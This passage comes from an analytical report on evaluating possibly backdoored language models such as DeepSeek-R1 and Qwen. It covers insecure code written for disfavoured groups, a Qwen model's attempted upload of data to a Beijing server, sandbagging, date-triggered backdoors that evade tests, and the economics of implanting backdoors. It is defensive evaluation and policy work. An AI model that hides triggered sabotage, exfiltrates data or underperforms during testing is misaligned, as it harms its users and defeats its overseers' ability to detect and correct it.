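CrowdStrike made 250 requests with each description, so the Tibetan figure comes to 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 for the baseline. A gap that size would appear by chance in roughly one of every 35 comparisons, and CrowdStrike made about 120. Its broader claim, that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, is better supported because it draws on more responses.

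These groups are also plausible targets for Chinese state hackers, but several details are evidence against sabotage. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests for Falun Gong, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning, whereas a saboteur would want the group to run the code. In one example for a Tibetan bank, the model wrote passwords and keys into the program itself and produced invalid PHP. In another, it built a website for Uyghurs that let anyone open the administrator's page. A developer would probably notice these errors. The effect is also modest. Code for the Tibetan control system was about 1.4 times as likely to be vulnerable, while the models that Hubinger and colleagues deliberately sabotaged wrote up to five times as many vulnerabilities after the trigger.

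CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which narrow training changes a model's behavior much more widely than the trainer intended. Training that taught DeepSeek-R1 to treat "Falun Gong" as bad may also have taught it to behave badly whenever the name appears. That explanation fits Booz Allen's result less well, because that result involved a US federal agency rather than a group banned in China.

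Counting vulnerabilities will probably not settle the question of intent for either model. A saboteur has to find and exploit the flaw later, so a flaw that recurs in a recognizable form would be more useful. Flaws that are side effects should be spread across many kinds of mistake. Researchers could check whether Qwen3-Coder's extra flaws for US agencies are mostly the same flaw, and whether that flaw is rare in its other code. Both findings together would be much stronger evidence of sabotage than a 130% rise in a combined score.

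### The upload to Beijing

The same question arose about an action when a Qwen model tried to send a file to a Beijing server in October 2026. Cohere, which caught the attempt, said the behavior occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. If each of the agency's 10,000 tasks took 30 actions, the agency would expect at most about three such attempts, and only a grader that checked network requests would detect them. A service with 10 million agent actions a week could have as many as 100 attempts in that time.

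The model sent placeholder text to an Alibaba Cloud address. A spy would want to send something valuable, and to an address that doesn't point back to the publisher. When Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command to complete, the model sometimes filled in Alibaba addresses there too. This fits the outside researchers' suggestion that the model had picked up a habit from its training exercises. Critics objected that prompting the model this way steers it toward the behavior. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without such prompting, and said it could not tell whether anyone had intended it.

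Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes 64 replays of the moment before the upload. Replays can measure how often the model uploads in that situation, and varying the details could show which ones trigger the behavior. But the model could make the same upload at the same rate whether the behavior was accidental or planted. To learn which it was, investigators would need Alibaba's training data or information from someone who worked on the model.

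### When implanting a backdoor pays

Without direct evidence of intent, the agency can ask whether sabotage would be in a publisher's interest. Let G be what the publisher gains from a backdoor that nobody exposes, L what it loses if someone does, and d the probability of exposure. On average, implanting pays only if

(1 − d) × G − d × L > 0

which rearranges to

d < G / (G + L)

If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 10%, and any higher chance of exposure makes the backdoor a bad bet.

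The d in this formula is the chance that anyone ever exposes the backdoor and traces it to the publisher, so it can be much higher than the power of one agency's test. If six testers each have an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11%. Testers tend to use the same benchmarks, so their chances aren't independent and the true figure will be lower. But the publisher can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and researchers can examine them years later with better tools.

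There is some reason to trust a large commercial publisher, because it would lose customers everywhere if someone proved it had sabotaged a model. But a backdoor in a widely used model reaches more targets, so popularity increases the potential gain from sabotage as well as the potential loss.

State backing changes the calculation further. A government may value access to a foreign ministry far more than the publisher values its sales abroad. It can also punish a publisher that refuses. If refusing costs R, the publisher compares implanting with that loss instead of with zero, and the threshold becomes

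d < (G + R) / (G + L)

If a publisher would lose nine times as much from exposure as it would gain by implanting hidden behavior undetected, and would lose nothing by refusing, it does better on average by implanting only when the chance of exposure is below 10%. That threshold rises to 50% if refusing would lose the publisher four times the gain. If refusing would lose it as much as exposure, implanting is the better choice at any chance of exposure below 100%.

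Deniability also weakens deterrence. The publisher suffers the full loss only if people believe it acted deliberately, and the three ambiguous cases show how hard intent is to prove. If investigators have a 20% chance of finding a backdoor but can show intent for only a quarter of those they find, d is 5%, which is below the 10% threshold. Exploitable flaws in code suit a saboteur because the publisher can blame them on bad training even after someone finds them.

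The publisher also chooses what to implant, and it will choose something that the known tests miss. A high average catch rate therefore won't deter it if one kind of backdoor always gets through. Deterrence depends on the detection rate for the best-hidden backdoor the publisher can build, or on the publisher's guess at that rate. Testers who keep some methods secret may deter sabotage just by making that rate harder to guess.

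All of this applies to a company that weighs its own interests. A rogue employee risks a job and perhaps prison, but not the company's revenue. Someone who poisons web pages anonymously has almost nothing to lose, so L is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%. Deterrence therefore makes a backdoor planted as company policy less likely, has less effect on the likelihood of one compelled by a state, and hardly changes the likelihood of one planted by a rogue employee or through poisoned web pages.

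### Whether national origin counts as evidence

Booz Allen wants the US government to block Chinese and other untrusted models by default in government and critical infrastructure. It argues that, even without proof of sabotage, agencies should not deploy models that nobody can prove trustworthy, and that US law on supply-chain risk already permits restrictions by country. China in effect keeps American models out of its government. Booz Allen also points to telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which the United States let spread for a decade and is still removing at a cost of billions. By that reasoning, blocking Chinese models now would cost less than removing them after developers have built them into software everywhere. Booz Allen is less strict with private companies, which it would allow to use such models in sensitive coding work after independent testing, under contractual controls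 and continuous monitoring.

In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to The Indian Express.

Matsuoka argues that a developer's country, jurisdiction and brand are neither evidence of a backdoor nor a category of technical risk. Anyone who handles the weights could implant something, so he wants evaluators to judge each exact file by its history and behavior. Kaplan partly agrees, calling China the best-documented case but "not a special one", and says the same logic applies to Western labs.

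In a separate Semafor article, the China technology expert Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server a model runs on, regardless of who made the model. This addresses the concern about a Chinese company storing its users' data, but not the concern about an implanted behavior, because an agent on the agency's own server can still send email or write flawed code.

Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Matsuoka is right that a model's nationality can't show what its weights contain, since two identical files would behave identically whether they came from Hangzhou or San Francisco. But an agency that can't read the weights has to estimate how likely sabotage was, and for that it can reasonably consider who had power over the publisher and what they wanted. These facts affect the probability that a state compelled sabotage, and perhaps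 that the company chose it as policy, but have little bearing on the risk of a rogue employee or poisoned data. The estimate also depends on which agency is making it. A US agency has more to fear from Beijing than from Washington, while a Chinese ministry could reasonably conclude the opposite, given Dual_EC_DRBG. Nobody has data showing how much a publisher's circumstances should change the estimate.

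Booz Allen's own results fit poorly with a ban by country. The ban would exclude Kimi K2.5, which wrote the most secure code in the test and showed no change for US government users. If models must be proven trustworthy, American models would fail too, because no current method can provide that proof. A ban would protect the agencies it covers from the publishers it names, but it could also weaken deterrence for everyone else, because a company that has already lost its American customers has less to lose if someone exposes a backdoor.

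A model's origin is also becoming harder to establish. Semafor notes that the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 on a Kimi model. It also describes an American lab that trained a new model on a DeepSeek model's answers and found that the censorship did not carry over. In CrowdStrike's earlier coding tests, by contrast, a smaller Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses often showed more extreme political effects than DeepSeek-R1 itself. An agency that buys an American product may be running weights that originated in China, so a rule about origin would be useful only if the supplier disclosed the model's full lineage.

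## From a clean result to a deployment decision

After a clean result, the agency still has to decide whether to use the model, and for what. It can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of sabotage from its earlier suspicion of the publisher and how likely its tests were to detect sabotage. The expected harm at that probability depends on what the agency lets the model do.

### Bayes' rule for a clean result

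Write π for the prior, the probability of sabotage that the agency assigned before the test from what it knew about the publisher. Write d for the detection power and f for the false alarm rate. A sabotaged model passes with probability 1 − d, and a model without an implanted behavior passes with probability 1 − f. After a clean result, the odds of sabotage are

π/(1 − π) × (1 − d)/(1 − f)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. With a prior of 20%, the odds start at 0.25. If d is 90% and f is 0, a clean result multiplies them by 0.1, which gives 0.025. Dividing 0.025 by 1.025 converts these odds to a probability of 2.4%.

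The table gives the probability of sabotage after a clean result when f is 0.

| Prior | d = 5% | d = 50% | d = 90% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 19% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.25% |

If the test has 5% power, a clean result barely changes the agency's suspicion. A clean result from a strong test lowers it much more, but doesn't cancel a large difference in priors. An agency that starts at 20% and gets a clean result from a test with 90% power is still more suspicious than one that starts at 1% and runs no test.

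Nobody has good data for the prior, so the most useful result an evaluator can report is the fraction (1 − d)/(1 − f), which each reader can combine with their own prior. A US agency and a Chinese ministry could then draw different conclusions from the same evaluation of the same model without disagreeing about the test.

False alarms weaken a clean result. If f is 50% and d is 90%, the fraction is 0.2 instead of 0.1. If f equals d, a clean result changes nothing, and if f is larger than d, it should make the agency more suspicious. In the sandbagging game described earlier, the blue team with training access suspected one of the two sandbaggers and two of the three harmless models. Taken at face value, those counts give a fraction of 1.5, so a pass from that team would raise the odds of sandbagging by half.

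Five models are too few to give a reliable result, and small counts also make more encouraging results unreliable. The counts for Hasan and Hossain's loops give a fraction of 0.2, but it rises to about 1.4 when both rates are set to their unfavorable 95% limits. The agency can bring f close to 0 by investigating every flag and dismissing the false ones, but d falls each time an investigator wrongly dismisses a true one.

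### Why a second clean result adds less

A backdoor that escaped the first test usually doesn't have the same chance of being caught the second time, so running the test again doesn't justify multiplying by the same fraction again.

Suppose the agency's 1% prior is split evenly between a backdoor triggered by a year and one triggered by a secret phrase. The agency's date sweep detects the year trigger 90% of the time and never detects the phrase trigger, so the sweep's average power is 45%.

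| Clean date sweeps | Probability of sabotage if every miss were independent | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| 2 | 0.30% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.50% |

After five sweeps, the agency that multiplies underestimates the risk by a factor of ten. The sweeps have practically eliminated the risk from the year trigger, but they can't reduce the 0.5% risk from the phrase trigger, because none of them includes the phrase. Even this example is optimistic, because it assumes that each sweep has an independent chance of catching a year trigger, which isn't true if the grader can't recognize the payload.

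A weaker test of a different kind would help more than repeating the date sweep. If the agency follows its first sweep with a test that catches only 20% of phrase triggers, the probability of sabotage falls to 0.45%, lower than date sweeps alone could bring it.

If ten laboratories run the same public benchmarks in 2026 with the real date in the prompt, their ten clean reports are little stronger evidence than one against a backdoor set to trigger in 2027. More runs do keep lowering the rule-of-three upper limit on the rate of natural failures, though, which may be why people expect them to keep lowering the probability of sabotage.

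### Expected loss in three uses

The agency can turn a probability of sabotage into an expected loss:

expected loss = posterior × chance that the trigger arrives × damage if the payload works

The posterior is the probability of sabotage after the test. The chance that the trigger arrives depends on what the model reads in a given deployment, and the damage depends mostly on the model's permissions. Matsuoka notes that an agent without write access can't delete protected data by itself, and that a model on an isolated network can't "phone home", whatever its weights contain. Conversely, a clean model that is only somewhat easy to mislead can do substantial harm if its harness gives it too much power.

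The table shows the expected loss for three ways the agency might use its model, after a clean result from a weak test and from a strong one. The prior is 1%, and the chances of delivery and the damage figures are invented.

| Use | Chance the trigger arrives | Damage if the payload works | Expected loss, 5% power | Expected loss, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text summaries on an offline computer | 50% | $20,000 | $95 | $10 |
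| Code that people review | 50% | $2 million | $9,500 | $1,000 |
| Agent holding credentials | 80% | $50 million | $380,000 | $40,000 |

A backdoor in a model on an offline computer could still be triggered by the date on the computer's clock or by a secret phrase in a document that someone wants summarized. But the worst the model can do there is write a misleading summary, and staff can check important summaries against the originals. The damage would be much larger if ministers made decisions from the summaries and nobody read the documents.

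Reviewed code is riskier because it eventually runs somewhere, with whatever permissions that system has. Review lowers the risk less than one might hope, since Booz Allen reported that the flaws in its coding test passed standard review. But an outsider still has to find and exploit the flaw, which gives the agency time to discover it, whereas an agent with credentials can do damage in one step.

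With these figures, raising the detection power from 5% to 90% cuts the expected loss by a factor of about nine. Removing the credentials and having people review the code cuts it by a factor of 40, and doesn't depend on an estimate of detection power. The agency can also restrict the agent partially, for instance by giving it access to one repository at a time and requiring approval for outgoing connections. Matsuoka counts independent control over an agent's actions and protected recovery systems among the most reliable defenses.

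The table also helps set a testing budget. The stronger test is worth up to $340,000 for the agent with credentials, but only $85 for the offline summaries. With a 20% prior, the expected loss from the agent would be about $7.7 million even after a clean result on the weak test, so the agency would probably look for another model.

An expected loss of $380,000 here means a 0.76% chance of losing $50 million. A large government can perhaps treat that chance as equivalent to a certain loss of $380,000, but an office that couldn't recover from losing $50 million shouldn't.

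### Scattered and simultaneous failures

Expected loss also leaves out timing. Suppose 1,000 offices use the same agent, each for 200 tasks a day, 250 days a year. If the agent fails by accident on one task in 10,000, the offices will see about 20 failures a day, or 5,000 a year. Now suppose the agent never fails by accident but has a backdoor that makes every task fail from a certain date. In an eight-hour working day, the offices would reach 5,000 failures in the first 12 minutes. If someone then switched off every agent, the total for the year would be the same as with the accidental failures.

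The offices can plan for 20 scattered failures a day. They can pay a repair team, restore files from backups, and use the early failures to fix the cause before it affects more people. If every office fails on the same morning, the repair team has 1,000 customers at once, without warning. Matsuoka notes that this correlated exposure violates the usual assumption that failures are independent. In his hypothetical example, the agents can also alter the backups, so restoring them may fail or bring the hidden rule back.

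An agency that accepts one scattered failure in 10,000 tasks therefore shouldn't accept the same average rate from a possible backdoor, which could cause many failures at once. It should spend money on lowering the rate of natural failures. To limit the damage from simultaneous failures, it needs a way to stop every agent quickly, backups that no agent can access, and a limit on how many offices depend on one model. It could also run a few agents on harmless copies of real work with the date set a month ahead, so that a backdoor triggered by a date would activate there first.

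### Britain's evaluation of Huawei

The UK government faced a similar decision about telecom equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 to examine products that British phone and broadband operators used. Huawei's British subsidiary owned HCSEC, and in 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned whether it could be independent enough of Huawei's headquarters, according to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). The following year the government set up an oversight board. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board from the time the NCSC was created, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Outside auditors checked HCSEC's independence every year.

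HCSEC had far more access to Huawei's products than anyone has to an untrusted model. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes 38 staff, whose jobs required the same clearance as the intelligence services, working in a building that Huawei had approved to hold all its source code. They could test equipment on copies of operators' networks, and they completed 39 product evaluations in 2018. On a visit to Shanghai, NCSC staff had Huawei's engineers run queries on the company's live development database.

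Even so, HCSEC had trouble establishing what it was examining. For years, Huawei's headquarters had sent it only part of the source code. When Huawei delivered the code again in 2017, every new package contained more than before, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). HCSEC also had to show that Huawei had built the software in British networks from the code HCSEC had read. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that HCSEC couldn't do this for most products, though it had succeeded for eight builds by the end of 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). The agency, by contrast, has the exact model file it will run but can't read it.

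Readable code didn't make a complete search possible either. Lawfare reproduces a passage in which the parliamentary committee quoted the intelligence agency GCHQ as saying that "it is just impossible to go through that much code" and be sure of having found everything.

### The defects and the question of intent

In 2018 HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to operators. One release of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. A later release had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006. On a circuit board that handled untrusted traffic, about 11% of direct calls to one family of memory-copying functions used unsafe variants, which Huawei's own rules prohibited.

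In some places, Huawei's developers had redefined a safe function's name so that it called an unsafe one. Someone reading the main code would see the safe name and might assume the problem was gone. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice". The developers could have been concealing poor work from their own managers rather than helping a foreign intelligence service.

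The same report says that the NCSC "does not believe that the defects identified are a result of Chinese state interference". This judgment covers only the cause of the defects HCSEC had found, not any undiscovered ones, and the report warns that a range of attackers could exploit the known flaws whatever their cause. Li and Soo went further in the *South China Morning Post*, writing that the board had "ruled out" state interference as the cause. Huawei quoted the report's sentence to defend itself in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019).

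### What "limited assurance" meant

In its *2016 Annual Report*, the HCSEC Oversight Board assured the government that any national security risks from Huawei's involvement in critical networks "have been sufficiently mitigated". By 2018, it could give "only limited assurance" of this because of shortcomings in Huawei's engineering and doubts about its builds. The board repeated the phrase in 2019 and 2020, adding in 2020 that British networks were no more vulnerable than the year before. The level of assurance described how well the board thought the risks could be managed, so it could stay low without any new danger.

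The board also explained that even limited assurance depended on Britain's fairly good understanding of the defects in the existing equipment, which came largely from HCSEC, and on the NCSC's power to direct Huawei to fix them if necessary. By contrast, an agency with a clean result for an open-weight model has no list of the model's defects, and a publisher that gives its weights away has no obligation to repair them.

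HCSEC's discoveries also showed that it could find defects of that kind. A clean result provides no such demonstration.

The assurance applied only to the products HCSEC had examined. Four British operators ran five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station software in 2019, and HCSEC had to analyze each one. In its *Annual Report 2021*, the HCSEC Oversight Board insisted that the NCSC be free to choose which products HCSEC tests, after a contractual matter had limited that choice in practice. An agency testing a model has similar reasons to test the exact file it will run and to choose the tests itself.

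### How Britain limited Huawei's role

The NCSC restricted Huawei without waiting for proof of sabotage. Its technical director, Ian Levy, said, "We've never 'trusted' Huawei" (Express & Star, *Huawei risk can be mitigated, cyber security experts say*, 2020). In advice to operators, the NCSC (2020) said it treated Huawei as a high-risk vendor for reasons including the company's large share of the British market, a Chinese law under which the state could order it to harm the UK, China's record of cyberattacks, and Huawei's poor engineering. The NCSC did not cite a discovered backdoor. It also told operators not to assume that every high-risk vendor is Chinese.

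The restrictions depended on what the equipment did:

- Operators should keep high-risk vendors out of a network's core functions, such as authentication and management, where the NCSC said the risk "cannot be managed".
- In other parts of 5G and full-fiber networks, a high-risk vendor could supply at most 35% of each type of equipment.
- Operators should use no equipment from such vendors in sensitive networks, such as those directly involved in running the government.

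The NCSC's rules follow similar reasoning, although it didn't publish a probability of sabotage or calculate an expected loss. Equipment in the core could do so much damage that no test result HCSEC could offer would justify using it there. For model weights, the counterpart to core equipment is an agent that holds credentials. The 35% cap limits how much of a network could fail at once, and the NCSC set it to balance the risk from the vendor against the need for more than one supplier. It also told operators never to use two high-risk vendors in the same network, because it believed nobody could manage that risk effectively.

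In July 2020 the NCSC told operators not to buy Huawei 5G equipment affected by new US sanctions. The sanctions would force Huawei to redesign its products without American technology, and the NCSC said it could no longer offer sufficient assurance about the redesigned equipment. It expected the new products to be too hard to evaluate and took that as a sufficient reason not to use them, even though HCSEC hadn't failed them in a test.

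Britain could impose such restrictions partly because other vendors existed, and an agency with no good alternative model may accept more risk. Another weakness of the precedent is that HCSEC belonged to the company it was evaluating. Auditors found HCSEC's independence satisfactory, but they didn't assess the quality of its technical work.

### Wording for an evaluation report

What happened to the sentence about state interference suggests that people will quote an evaluator's most reassuring words without their context. An evaluator who never looked for a backdoor could also truthfully write "We found no evidence of a backdoor." It is safer to state in the same sentence what was tested and how often those tests catch a planted behavior, so that anyone who quotes the sentence has to quote its limits too.

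The agency could write its report as follows. The results are invented, and the brackets mark details it would fill in.

> The agency tested [model and file hash] between [dates], with [harness, tools, permissions and sampling temperature]. It ran 10,000 programming tasks, drawn at random from its own records for the past year, and its grader flagged none of them. In a separate check, the grader caught 90% of known destructive actions and 10% of known exploitable flaws. For tasks like those tested, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 3,000 for destructive actions and 1 in 330 for exploitable flaws. These limits cover accidental failures but not behavior that someone designed to stay hidden during tests. To look for hidden behavior, the agency ran three tasks dated in each year from 2027 to 2046. It also ran tasks under its own name and under invented names, and with each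 of its tools connected. The grader flagged none of these. The agency did not test secret phrases, documents from outside, triggers that build up over several turns, or combinations of conditions. It measured the detection power of its date tests on copies of a model it trusts. The tests flagged 30 of 30 copies in which a year triggered a destructive action, 8 of 30 in which a year triggered an exploitable flaw, and 0 of 30 with nothing planted. At 95% confidence, the tests' power is at least 90% for destructive actions and at least 14% for exploitable flaws, and their false alarm rate is at most 10%. The agency has not measured its power against any other trigger or payload. If a backdoor in this model would resemble the planted ones, the clean result cuts the odds of a destructive action triggered by a year to about a tenth of the reader's earlier estimate, and cuts the odds of an exploitable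 flaw triggered by a year by about a seventh. The agency claims no reduction for other kinds of sabotage. It approves this model for writing code that its staff will review before use, but not for work that requires credentials. It will test again before changing the weights, the harness, the tools or the permissions.
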